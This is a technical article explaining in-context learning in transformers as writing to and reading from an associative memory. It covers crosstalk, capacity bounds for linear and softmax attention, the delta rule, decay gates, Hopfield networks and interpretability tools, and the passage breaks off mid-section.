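# In-Context Learning as Writing to an Associative Memory, and What the Idea Offers Interpretability

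## What an attention layer stores and how it is read

In-context learning is a language model's use of facts or examples in its prompt to answer later parts of the same prompt. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. Take the prompt "Ruth's locker is red. Omar's locker is green. Pavel's locker is blue. Ruth's locker is". Current language models continue it with "red". They cannot have learned this in training, because the lockers were made up afterward. The model must therefore store the fact about Ruth somewhere internally between reading the first sentence and predicting "red".

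An associative memory stores each content under an address and returns it when given a similar address. According to one account, each attention layer writes pairs of addresses and contents into such a memory while the model processes the prompt, and reads the contents back by the similarity of their addresses. Engineers and brain theorists have studied these memories since the 1960s, and they know a good deal about how many items fit and how the items interfere with one another. If attention layers work this way, those results should predict when a language model recalls a fact from its prompt and when it gets the fact wrong.

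Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean more than recall. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two uses of the term. One is few-shot learning, where the model does a task after seeing several worked examples in the prompt. The other is a model's general tendency to predict a text better the more of it the model has read, which they measure by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. Recalling a locker colour is about the simplest ability that could contribute to either.

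A language model represents each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, as a vector (a list of numbers). A transformer, the standard design, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes attention layers, which carry information between tokens, as alternating with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Inside an attention layer, three trained matrices turn each token's vector into a key, a value and a query. The value is the content the layer stores, and the key is its address. The layer matches the query against the keys of all tokens so far. A layer usually does this several times in parallel, in separate attention heads, each with its own keys, values and queries and therefore its own memory.

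Feed-forward blocks can count as associative memories too. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats them as such and distinguishes them from attention layers by how long their contents last. A feed-forward block holds associations from training, such as the name of a celebrity. In-context learning concerns the attention layer's temporary memory, which holds associations from the prompt, such as the name of someone the text has just introduced, until the model finishes its answer.

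### A memory of fixed size

The memory is easiest to see in linear attention, a simplified form of the layer. In the notation of Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, with keys, values and queries as row vectors and a matrix $S$ that starts out as all zeros, the write and the read at token $t$ are

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad r_t = q_t S_t.$$

(Many versions first pass keys and queries through a fixed function. The argument works the same way without it.) The product $k_t^\top v_t$ is a table: its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of the key times the $j$-th number of the value. A write adds this table to the matrix, and a read multiplies the matrix by the query. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

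$$r_t = \sum_{s \le t} (q_t \cdot k_s)\, v_s,$$

so a read returns a sum of all the values written so far, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the query. The dot product serves as the measure of similarity. It is 1 for two identical vectors of length 1, and 0 for two vectors at right angles.

Suppose a head has stored two pairs, with keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both keys have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6. The top row of the matrix is then $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ and the bottom row is $0.8\,v_2$. A query equal to $k_1$ picks out the top row:

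$$k_1 S = v_1 + 0.6\,v_2.$$

The head returned the right value plus more than half of a wrong one. The unwanted part is crosstalk, the contribution of other stored items to a read when their keys overlap with the query. If the second key had been $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the first, the read would have returned $v_1$ alone.

Whether the crosstalk causes an error depends on how the later layers use the result. Suppose $v_1$ stands for "red", $v_2$ stands for "green", and the later layers pick the colour with the larger coefficient. They pick red, because its coefficient is 1 and green's is 0.6. If green is stored again under a third key that also has a dot product of 0.6 with $k_1$, the read becomes $v_1 + 1.2\,v_2$, and the model wrongly answers green even though it has deleted nothing.

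Crosstalk also leaves both stored values recoverable, even though the obvious query returns a mixture of them. With the original two pairs in the matrix, the query $(1, -0.75)$ has a dot product of 1 with $k_1$ and 0 with $k_2$, so it returns exactly $v_1$. This method stops working in general once the head has stored more pairs than its keys have dimensions, which raises the question of capacity.

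The additive rule does not replace the old value when a fact changes. If the prompt later includes the fact that Ruth has painted her locker white, and the head writes "white" under $k_1$, the next read returns red and white at equal strength. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) describes this defect as writing "without checking what the existing state already predicts" for the key. Many newer models therefore use the delta rule, which stores only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key.

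The matrix $S$ has the same number of entries after ten tokens as after ten thousand, so it is called a fixed-size memory. Researchers also call it the state. Some models that aren't labeled "linear attention" use it too. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) says that xLSTM, Mamba and RWKV, three families of language models built to handle long texts efficiently, rely on the same associative memory with gates added. The simplest gate multiplies the whole matrix by a number below 1 before each write, so old pairs fade.

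### A list that grows

Most large language models use softmax attention instead, and it stores things differently. The layer keeps every key and every value in a list, the key-value cache. When a query arrives, the layer takes its dot product with every key in the list, exponentiates the results, and divides by their total so that the weights add up to 1:

$$r_t = \sum_{s \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}\, v_s.$$

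(Real models also divide the dot products by a constant.) A "write" to this memory consists of adding one more entry to the list.

The exponential lets a read pick out one item. With the two keys from before and the query $(1, 0)$, softmax attention returns about $0.60\,v_1 + 0.40\,v_2$, which is no cleaner than linear attention. If the query is ten times longer, the dot products are 10 and 6, and the softmax weights are 0.98 and 0.02. Linear attention with the same query returns $10\,v_1 + 6\,v_2$, which has the same proportion of the wrong value as before. Training can make queries and keys longer, so a softmax head can learn to concentrate its weight on one item in a way that a linear head cannot.

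Fixed-size memories and softmax attention are both associative memories by the definition above, but we should not expect them to fail in the same way, because they store pairs differently. A fixed-size memory holds all its pairs in one matrix, which every new pair changes, so an early fact can decay until no query recovers it. Softmax attention adds each new pair to a key-value cache without changing the old ones. An early fact therefore stays intact for as long as the cache keeps it, and if the model gets it wrong, the fault lies in the read or in what earlier layers put into the keys and values.

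The list helps only because the layer reads it with the exponential. Irie and Gershman point out that a layer that stored every pair but read them with plain dot products would produce the same output as the fixed-size matrix, however long the list grew. The list also gets longer with every token, and every read goes through all of it, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) describes a compromise, a layer that compresses every token into a matrix and keeps exact copies only of the pairs that the matrix had predicted worst.

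Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to treat softmax and linear attention as the same kind of memory. Zhong and colleagues show that softmax attention, without the division by the total, can be written as a matrix memory with keys mapped into a space of infinitely many dimensions. No computer could store that matrix, but the same kind of analysis then applies to both softmax and linear attention. Qiao matches each write rule of linear attention to a model of animal learning, but finds no exact match for softmax attention and declines to transfer any predictions to it.

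### How a name comes to address a colour

The example has so far assumed that "red" is stored under a key related to Ruth, but the formulas don't guarantee this. An attention layer computes the key and the value for a position from the same vector, so in the first layer the token "red" gets a key about redness, which a query about Ruth would match only by chance. A later layer can store "red" under a key related to Ruth only if an earlier layer has brought information about Ruth to that position.

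The best-known circuit that does this involves an induction head. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and it raises the model's score for that token as the next output (copying). Given A B … A, it predicts B. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it. The induction head's keys then describe the preceding token and its values describe the present one, which makes them a memory of which token followed which. Induction heads appear in models with two attention layers but not in models with one, as expected if the previous-token head has to act first.

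A head that matches only the current token can't solve the locker prompt. The token "is" comes right before "red", "green" and "blue", so all three colours match equally well. Either the match has to include the name further back, or earlier layers have to carry the name forward. Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that large models contain looser versions of the induction head that match on this kind of similarity, and that these heads account for most in-context learning. They call their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for the claim about most in-context learning in large models.

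### Where the idea comes from

The first associative memories of this type were models of the brain. Holograms were a popular analogy for memory in the 1960s, because a hologram spreads each stored image over the whole plate. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argued that other devices could improve on the hologram's attractive features. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, gave the rule in the form used above, which adds up the products of key vectors and data vectors in a matrix and multiplies the matrix by a key to recall the data. He showed that recall is perfect when all keys are at right angles to each other, and he called the error that occurs otherwise "crosstalk". He noted that crosstalk can have either sign, so it may add to the stored data or cancel part of it. In his simulation, he superimposed patterns of 140 elements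 in one memory and recovered most of a pattern from part of it.

Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, arrived at the same rule by modelling neurons. If the connection between two cells changes in proportion to the product of their activities, then presenting one pattern of a stored pair brings back its partner "plus a calculable amount of noise". The noise comes from the other stored patterns. Because it can be calculated, researchers now hope to use the same mathematics to predict a language model's errors.

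In these models the researcher chose the patterns, and the next step was to let a network learn what to store. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) trained one network, whose slow weights change only during training, to produce rapid weight changes in a second network. The second network's fast weights served as short-term memory. In one experiment the system had to remember which of three parking slots held a car while it also received random distracting inputs, and it learned the task within 6,000 time steps. One of his two methods for producing the changes used the same key-times-value write, multiplying an output for the sending unit by an output for the receiving unit. His *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) presents the scheme as an economical alternative to recurrent networks, since a single weight may be enough to hold temporary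 information that would otherwise occupy a whole unit.

In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) linked fast weights to attention. They gave a recurrent network a fast matrix that decayed a little at each step, and added to it the outer product of the network's current state with itself. They showed that multiplying this matrix by a new state is the same as comparing the new state with each past state and adding up the past states in proportion to the match.

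*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) extends the argument to transformers. Without the softmax, an attention layer computes a product of the query, the stored keys and the stored values, which can be multiplied in any grouping. Multiplying the query by the keys first gives attention over a list, while multiplying the keys by the values first gives the matrix $S$, which makes the layer a fast-weight network like those of the early 1990s. Linear attention in practice differs from those networks only in a normalising factor, which later work has found to be unnecessary.

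### A test task and three tools

The resemblance between attention and associative memory is well known, but Qiao objects that it has mostly served as a description. Knowing that a layer stores products of keys and values isn't enough to determine which facts a trained model will lose. That also requires a task in which the stored pairs are known exactly, and ways of looking inside the model while it does the task.

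In the associative recall task, the input lists key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model must give that key's value. Ba and colleagues used strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the right answer is 9. With only 20 recurrent units, their fast-weight network got 1.8 percent of the answers wrong, against 61 percent for an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time. With 100 units, neither made any errors, so the extra memory from fast weights helped only when the network had few units. In *Zoology* (2023), Arora and colleagues found that some models without attention solved the single-question form of the task perfectly but still recalled poorly in real text. Real text often requires several recalls at different places in one passage, so they introduced multi-query associative recall, in which the input repeats many keys.

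That version is now the usual one. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) uses a typical set-up, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values, and sequences six times as long as the number of pairs. Because the pairs are random, the model cannot use anything it learned about the world, and success shows only that a model can learn to recall when recall is its only task.

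Researchers rely mainly on three tools to look inside a model. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as the colour of Ruth's locker, from the model's activations, the vectors it computes along the way. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but does not show that the model uses it. In the two-pair example, a probe could learn the direction $(1, -0.75)$ and recover $v_1$ cleanly from the matrix, even though the model's own query gets a mixture.

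Patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. If a vector from a run in which Ruth's locker was green changes the answer from "red" to "green", then the answer depends on that vector. Ablation removes or silences a component, such as an attention head, to see what the model can no longer do. One known problem with ablation, noted in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), is that it can credit the wrong component with an effect.

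Disabling only one function of a head is a more precise test than removing the whole head. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports such a test on large language models doing few-shot tasks. Blocking only the induction pattern of attention in the chosen heads hurt performance as much as removing the heads altogether, and sometimes more.

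## How much a fixed-size memory can hold

Each new pair written to a fixed-size memory adds a little crosstalk to later reads, but the memory never reaches a hard limit as a list with a maximum length does. Its capacity is the number of pairs at which reads start to fail some stated test. For a single 128-by-128 matrix, reasonable tests give capacities from a few dozen pairs to more than a thousand.

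### Signal and crosstalk

Suppose a head has stored $n$ pairs by the additive rule, every key has length 1, and the query equals one of the stored keys, $k_m$. The read then splits into two parts:

$$r_m = v_m + \sum_{j \neq m} (k_m \cdot k_j)\, v_j.$$

The first part is the right value, or signal, and the sum is the crosstalk. The crosstalk vanishes if all the keys are at right angles to each other, but a space of $d_k$ dimensions has room for only $d_k$ such keys. Schlag and colleagues concluded that linear attention must make retrieval errors once it stores more pairs than its keys have dimensions. In their test with 64-dimensional keys, errors began to build up at about 60 pairs. The keys in their model were learned, so training could move them close to right angles.

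With random keys, crosstalk sets in much earlier. Let every key and value point in an independent random direction. The dot product of two keys is then 0 on average, and its square is $1/d_k$ on average, because the squares of a unit vector's $d_k$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special. The squared length of the crosstalk contains one term for each of the other $n-1$ values, weighted by the squared dot product of the keys. It also contains terms that mix two different values, but those average out to 0. This leaves

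$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r_m - v_m\|^2 = \frac{n-1}{d_k},$$

which Qiao proves as an exact result. For a head with $d_k = 128$, storing 33 pairs gives an expected squared error of $32/128 = 0.25$, so the crosstalk is typically half as long as the signal. With 129 pairs the error is 1, and the crosstalk is as strong as the signal. If the keys were at right angles, the same matrix could return 128 values with no error at all.

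### Reconstructing a value or picking it from a set

Qiao's capacity theorem covers two tests. One is faithful reconstruction, where every read must come within a squared error $\delta$ of the stored value. If the keys have length $d_k$, all $n$ reads pass with high probability when $(n-1)/d_k$, multiplied by a correction that approaches 1 in high dimensions, is below $\delta$. The test fails when $n$ is well above $\delta d_k$. The capacity is therefore roughly proportional to $d_k$.

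The other test is identification, where the later layers only have to pick the right value from a known set, such as the colours in the locker prompt. They can do this by taking the dot product of the read with each candidate and choosing the largest. The right value scores about 1. A wrong value $v_i$ from the stored set scores

$$r_m \cdot v_i = v_m \cdot v_i + k_m \cdot k_i + \sum_{j \neq m,i} (k_m \cdot k_j)(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

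All three terms average 0. Their variances are $1/d_v$, $1/d_k$ and $(n-2)/(d_k d_v)$, where $d_v$ is the dimension of the values. With 129 pairs and 128 dimensions for both keys and values, the variances add up to about 0.023, so the wrong values score around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The highest score among the 128 wrong values is typically about 0.4, well below 1.

So even when the crosstalk is as strong as the signal, the model can still nearly always pick the right value. This is because the crosstalk is spread over all 128 dimensions of the value space, and a dot product with one candidate includes only the part along that candidate.

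As $n$ grows, the third variance dominates, and it stays small until $n$ approaches the product $d_k d_v$. Qiao's condition for identifying every pair is that the sum of $1/d_k$, $1/d_v$ and $n/(d_k d_v)$, times a factor that grows with the logarithm of $n$, stays below a constant. With $d_v = d_k$, this allows on the order of $d_k^2/\log d_k$ pairs, nearly the square of the key dimension. (In Qiao's measurements, capacity grew roughly in line with both predictions.)

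Qiao proves that a matrix can hold this many pairs, but not that it can't hold more. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, supply the missing half for keys and values with random Gaussian entries in $d$ dimensions. Their argument also explains the logarithm. A wrong value's score has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/d$, and the largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above 0. The best wrong value therefore catches up with the right one when

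$$d^2 = 2\,n \ln n.$$

They prove that this is the exact threshold as the dimensions grow. Some matrix gets every pair right when $n$ is below the threshold by a fixed proportion, and no matrix does when $n$ is above it by a fixed proportion. For $d = 128$ the formula gives about 1,160 pairs. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently derived the same threshold in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, using methods from statistical physics. The networks they trained at moderate sizes stored more than the formula predicts, so 1,160 is only a rough figure.

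The additive rule falls well short of this threshold. Barnfield and colleagues show that it needs $d^2$ to exceed $8\,n \ln n$, which allows only about 350 pairs at $d = 128$. A typical pair would still be recalled correctly at a much higher load, but the test requires every pair to be recalled, and for a few of them crosstalk lowers the score of the right value and raises the score of a wrong one. To reach the threshold, Barnfield and colleagues set aside a small share of the dimensions and use it to strengthen only the pairs that would otherwise fail. That requires knowing all the pairs in advance, whereas an attention layer has to write each pair as it arrives. We should therefore treat the $2\,n \ln n$ threshold as an upper limit for a head in a language model, and expect the head to store fewer pairs.

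The same matrix can thus hold 33, 350 or 1,160 pairs, depending on how the layer wrote to it and how later layers use the result of the read. If the result goes more or less directly to the output, where the model chooses one word from its vocabulary, identification is the relevant test. A large vocabulary makes this only slightly harder, because the best wrong score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. If a later layer instead uses the retrieved vector as a query for a second lookup, the crosstalk in the first read carries over into the second, so the first read has to be closer to a faithful reconstruction.

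Barnfield and colleagues also analyse a more lenient test, in which the right value only has to rank within some top fraction of the candidates, which later layers could then narrow down. Under this test, the number of pairs can grow in proportion to $d^2$, without the logarithmic factor.

### Writing only the difference

More capacity would not help the additive rule when a key's value changes. In another test by Schlag and colleagues, sequences of 40 pairs used only 20 different keys, so many keys received a new value partway through, and the model had to return the latest value. The additive rule failed, although the memory had more than enough dimensions for 20 keys.

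They replaced it with the delta rule, which works in three steps. When a new pair $k_t, v_t$ arrives, the layer first reads what the memory currently returns for that key, $\bar v_t = k_t S_{t-1}$. It then mixes the old and new values in proportions set by a write strength $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, which it computes from the token: $\beta_t v_t + (1-\beta_t)\bar v_t$. Finally it subtracts the old value from the matrix under $k_t$ and adds the mixture in its place. The three steps combine into

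$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t^\top (v_t - k_t S_{t-1}).$$

*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this update is also one step of gradient descent on the squared difference between $v_t$ and what the memory returns for $k_t$. When the memory already returns the right value, the difference is 0 and the layer writes nothing, whereas the additive rule would write the value again at full strength.

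Consider the earlier example with $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, now with the delta rule at full write strength, $\beta = 1$. The memory is empty at first, so the layer writes $v_1$ under $k_1$ unchanged. When the second pair arrives, the memory returns $0.6\,v_1$ for $k_2$, and the layer writes only the difference, $v_2 - 0.6\,v_1$. The two reads are then

$$k_2 S = 0.6\,v_1 + (v_2 - 0.6\,v_1) = v_2,$$

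$$k_1 S = v_1 + 0.6\,(v_2 - 0.6\,v_1) = 0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2.$$

The additive rule would have returned $0.6\,v_1 + v_2$ for $k_2$ and $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ for $k_1$, with crosstalk of 0.6 in both. The delta rule makes the read for the newer key, $k_2$, exact, but it reduces the signal in the read for $k_1$ from 1 to 0.64. The crosstalk in that read stays at 0.6, so the signal for red is now only slightly stronger than the one for green.

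Under the delta rule, if two keys have dot product $c$, reading with the older key returns $(1-c^2)\,v_1 + c\,v_2$, so the wrong value has the larger weight once $c$ exceeds about 0.62. Under the additive rule, one later pair of equal strength can never outweigh the first. The delta rule should therefore produce more retroactive interference, in which later items disturb the recall of earlier ones, when different facts have similar keys.

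If the prompt states the first fact again, $k_1$ returns exactly $v_1$, and $k_2$ returns $0.216\,v_1 + 0.64\,v_2$. The latest write again distorts what the other key returns, but the repetition has reduced the ratio of crosstalk to signal from 0.94 to 0.34.

Suppose that, later in the prompt, Ruth paints her red locker white. If the new pair has exactly the same key as the old one, the delta rule at full strength replaces red with white. At half strength, the memory would return an equal mixture of the two. A model that answers "red" after the update may therefore have written white too weakly or stored it under a key too different from the original.

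Yang and colleagues also show that the delta rule, like the additive rule, produces a sum of keys times values, but it stores corrected values such as $v_2 - 0.6\,v_1$. The split into signal and crosstalk therefore still applies, with the corrected values in place of the originals. Yang and colleagues used this form to train the model on many tokens in parallel, which the original algorithm could not do, and scaled it to 1.3 billion parameters.

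### Letting old pairs fade

Decay also limits crosstalk. With a decay factor $\gamma$ below 1, the additive write becomes

$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t.$$

A pair written $a$ steps ago then has strength $\gamma^a$. For random keys, the crosstalk when reading the newest pair is $(\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots)/d_k$, which stays below a fixed limit however long the text gets. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and $d_k = 128$, the limit is about 0.19, roughly the crosstalk in a memory that holds 25 pairs at full strength.

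But old facts fade whether or not they are still useful. In the same example, a pair's signal falls to the level of the crosstalk after about 40 further writes. Doubling the key dimension to 256 extends this by only 17 writes, because the signal shrinks exponentially. Qiao likewise finds that the capacity of a decaying memory depends mainly on its decay rate, not on $d_k$.

Decay and the delta rule also treat unrelated facts differently. A delta-rule write leaves a stored pair untouched if its key is at right angles to the new one, while decay weakens every pair at every step. Newer models let each token set its own decay factor, so they can learn to keep it near 1 until something needs clearing. Gated DeltaNet combines such a gate with the delta rule:

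$$S_t = g_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t^\top k_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t^\top v_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gate and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

The gate doesn't always help. Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, trained small models on associative recall and tested them on sequences 2 to 16 times longer than those in training. Adding a gate to a standard delta-rule model with 64-dimensional heads raised its average accuracy from 0.42 to 0.58. In a delta-rule model with a much larger memory, which stores pairs under expanded keys, adding a gate lowered it from 0.99 to 0.42. A plausible explanation is that clearing out old pairs helps when the memory is overloaded and hurts when it has spare capacity.

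### Keys and values that resemble each other

The keys in a real model aren't random. Names resemble other names, and the keys that a layer computes for them may overlap far more than random vectors would. To allow for this, we can replace the average $1/d_k$ with the actual squared dot products, which makes the crosstalk in a read of pair $i$

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (k_i \cdot k_j)^2.$$

Two other keys that each have a dot product of 0.6 with $k_i$ contribute 0.72. About 92 random keys in 128 dimensions would contribute as much.

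Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, build a theory on this sum. Their memory first expands each key into $R$ numbers with a random function, chosen so that the dot product of two expanded keys approximates a chosen measure of similarity, $K_{ij}$. They score a read by its cosine with the right value, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. If the values are random, the signal has length 1 and the crosstalk is roughly at right angles to it, so

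$$\cos(r_i, v_i) \approx \Big(1 + \frac{n-1}{R} + \sum_{j \neq i} K_{ij}^2\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

The term $(n-1)/R$ comes from the random expansion and shrinks as the memory grows. The sum of squared similarities doesn't shrink, so it limits recall no matter how large the memory is.

They tested the formula on embeddings, the vectors that image-recognition networks compute for pictures, without fitting any constants to the recall results. Across 72 conditions, the predicted cosine was off by 0.004 on average. Leaving the sum of similarities out of the formula raised this error to 0.29.

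In one comparison, keys of 2,048 dimensions overlapped so much that even an infinitely large memory would have reached an average cosine of only 0.65. Subtracting the average embedding from every key raised this limit to 0.98. Whitening, which rescales the main directions of variation to equal size, raised it to 0.996 even though it also cut the keys to 256 dimensions. The number of key dimensions can therefore be a poor guide to capacity.

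These results are good evidence that measured overlaps predict crosstalk in this kind of memory, but they don't establish it for language models. Zhang and colleagues used images and medical scans, and always queried with an exact copy of a stored key. A language model computes its queries and keys with different matrices, so a query won't exactly match a stored key.

Overlapping keys also reduce what the additive rule can store more than they reduce what a matrix could hold in principle. Giorlandino and colleagues note that correlations between the dimensions of Gaussian keys leave the threshold $d^2 = 2\,n \ln n$ unchanged, as long as the keys still vary in every direction. The best matrix can undo the correlations, much as the query $(1, -0.75)$ recovered $v_1$ exactly in the two-pair example.

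Correlated values also change the calculation, because the sum of squared dot products assumes that the wrong values point in unrelated directions. If two other keys each have a dot product of 0.6 with $k_1$ and both store "green", their contributions add up to $1.2\,v_2$, with a squared length of 1.44 instead of 0.72. If both store "red", the right answer, their crosstalk strengthens it. When values are correlated, the prediction has to include the dot products between values as well as between keys.

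Zhang and colleagues derived such a formula and tested it with keys from one image network and values from another, computed for the same pictures. The average prediction error fell from 0.113 to 0.004. In all 24 conditions of similar tests with two other networks, shuffling the values among the keys lowered the highest cosine the memory could reach. So recall is better when similar keys hold similar values.

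But a higher cosine doesn't necessarily make the right value easier to identify. Its lead over a rival starts from $1 - v_m \cdot v_i$, which is small when the two values are alike. So a prompt full of similar names with similar shades of red might give reads that are close to the right colour but hard to tell apart.

### The best possible arrangement of keys

Training can spread keys out more evenly than chance would, and the Welch bound limits how much this can achieve. Consider the table of dot products between all $n$ keys. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $d_k$ of them are above 0. The squared entries of the table add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the $d_k$ eigenvalues are equal, and then comes to $n^2/d_k$. Subtracting the $n$ diagonal entries and dividing by $n$ gives the least possible average crosstalk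 per read:

$$\frac{n}{d_k} - 1.$$

Dividing this by $n-1$ gives the Welch bound. Among $n > d_k$ keys, some pair has a squared dot product of at least $(n-d_k)/(d_k(n-1))$.

Random keys give $(n-1)/d_k$, so even a perfect arrangement lowers the average squared error by slightly less than 1. This makes a large difference at low loads. With 128 pairs in 128 dimensions, the crosstalk falls from 0.99 to 0, but with 1,280 pairs it falls only from 9.99 to 9. Ghriss and Chakraborty conclude that under ideal packing the signal is stronger than the crosstalk only while $n$ is below $2d_k$, or 256 pairs in this example. By this test, learned keys can therefore roughly double the capacity, but the capacity remains proportional to $d_k$.

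To raise capacity further, Ghriss and Chakraborty expand each key $k$ into the table of products $k^\top k$. The dot product of two expanded keys is the square of the original keys' dot product, so an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.01, and in the ideal case capacity rises to the order of $d_k^2$. This requires no extra trained weights, but the memory matrix becomes much larger, growing from 64 rows to 2,080 for 64-dimensional keys. The Welch bound applies to the expanded keys too, so the limit is still about two pairs per row. A finite matrix can gain capacity this way only by growing, whereas softmax attention, whose exponential corresponds to a matrix with infinitely many rows, can reach a capacity that grows exponentially with $d_k$.

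## Why softmax attention fails differently

Softmax attention keeps every key-value pair in a list, so later tokens can't damage earlier pairs. It can still return the wrong value, because each read divides a fixed total of attention among all the stored pairs. The right pair gets most of the attention only if its score is far enough above the others, and the margin it needs grows with the number of pairs.

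### One step of a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network is an associative memory that restores a stored pattern from a damaged copy. It starts from the copy and changes its state step by step to lower an energy, which has low points near the stored patterns. The classical network of 1982 computes the energy from the squared dot products between the state and each pattern, and its capacity, the number of patterns it can store, is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions $d$. Later researchers replaced the square with an $n$-th power, which raised the capacity to the order of $d^{n-1}$, and then with an exponential, which raised it to $2^{d/2}$ for binary patterns.

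Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to patterns of real numbers. If we call the $N$ stored patterns keys and the state a query, the energy is

$$E(q) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_i \exp(\beta\, q \cdot k_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|q\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The first term falls as the query moves toward a key, and the second stops the query from growing without limit. The slope of the energy is zero where the query equals a softmax-weighted average of the keys, and the update moves the query to that average:

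$$q_{\text{new}} = \sum_i \frac{\exp(\beta\, q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, q \cdot k_j)}\, k_i.$$

An attention head takes one such step, with $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$, and returns the weighted average of the values instead of the keys.

Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the network can store at least $\sqrt{p}\,c^{(d-1)/4}$ random patterns of equal length with probability $1-p$. The base $c$ grows with $\beta$ and with the length of the patterns. In one of their worked cases, with $d = 20$ dimensions, $p = 0.001$ and $c \approx 3.15$, the formula guarantees only about 7 patterns. The guarantee grows exponentially with $d$, so the same settings in 128 dimensions give about $10^{14}$. Both figures assume $\beta = 1$, but a transformer head with 128 dimensions has $\beta \approx 0.09$, which lowers the guarantee to about 100 patterns. A real head may hold far more than the proof guarantees,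 but the exponential only helps if the scores are large enough.

Retrieval also depends on how well a key is separated from its nearest rival:

$$\Delta_i = k_i \cdot k_i - \max_{j \neq i} k_i \cdot k_j.$$

If the query starts close enough to $k_i$, the error after one step is at most $2e(N-1)M e^{-\beta \Delta_i}$, where $M$ is the length of the longest key. This bound grows linearly with the number of items $N$ but shrinks exponentially with the separation $\Delta_i$. If a few keys are close to each other and far from the rest, the update instead settles near their average. A query about one of two people with nearly identical keys would return a blend of both people's locker colours.

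*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) adds that softmax retrieval is never exact, because every stored item keeps some weight. The paper's sparse alternatives to softmax can return a stored pattern exactly.

### Crosstalk under the exponential

Zhong and colleagues' matrix form of softmax attention makes its crosstalk directly comparable with that of a linear memory. Let $\kappa(x, y)$ be the weight that a query $x$ gives to the value stored under a key $y$. For random values, the squared length of the crosstalk divided by that of the signal is then

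$$N\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\kappa(k_i, k_j)^2]}{\kappa(k_i, k_i)^2}.$$

Zhong and colleagues assume keys with independent standard Gaussian entries, so a typical key has squared length $d_k$, and the dot product of two different keys has mean 0 and variance $d_k$. In the linear memory, $\kappa$ is the dot product itself, and the ratio is about $N/d_k$, as before. In the exponential memory, $\kappa(x, y) = \exp(x \cdot y/\sqrt{d_k})$. The exponent for a wrong key is then a standard normal number, so the squared weight averages $e^2$. The exponent for the right key is $\sqrt{d_k}$, so its squared weight is $e^{2\sqrt{d_k}}$. The ratio becomes

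$$N\,e^{2 - 2\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

With $d_k = 128$ and a million stored pairs, the linear memory has a ratio of about 7,800 and the exponential memory about 0.001. This calculation assumes that the query equals the stored key, and that both have the typical length. Relaxing either assumption changes the exponential result far more than the linear one:

| One million random pairs, $d_k = 128$ | Linear | Exponential |
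|---|---|---|
| Query equals the stored key | 7,800 | 0.001 |
| Query has cosine 0.5 with the stored key | 31,000 | 90 |
| Queries and keys are half as long | 7,800 | 4,000 |

The exponential memory is better in every row, but its advantage is huge only when queries closely match their keys and have large enough norms to produce large scores.

The right item can get a small share of the attention even when the crosstalk ratio is low. In the first row, the right key has a weight of about 82,000, while the million wrong keys have an average weight of 1.6 and together outweigh it 20 to 1. After the softmax division, the right item gets only about 5 percent of the attention. The read is still clean because the million wrong values are random, so they point in different directions and mostly cancel. If the wrong values share a direction, they add up instead, and the right item's share of the attention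 matters a great deal.

### Competition between similar keys

Suppose the right item has score $s$ and each of $k$ competitors has score $s - \Delta$. The right item's share of attention is

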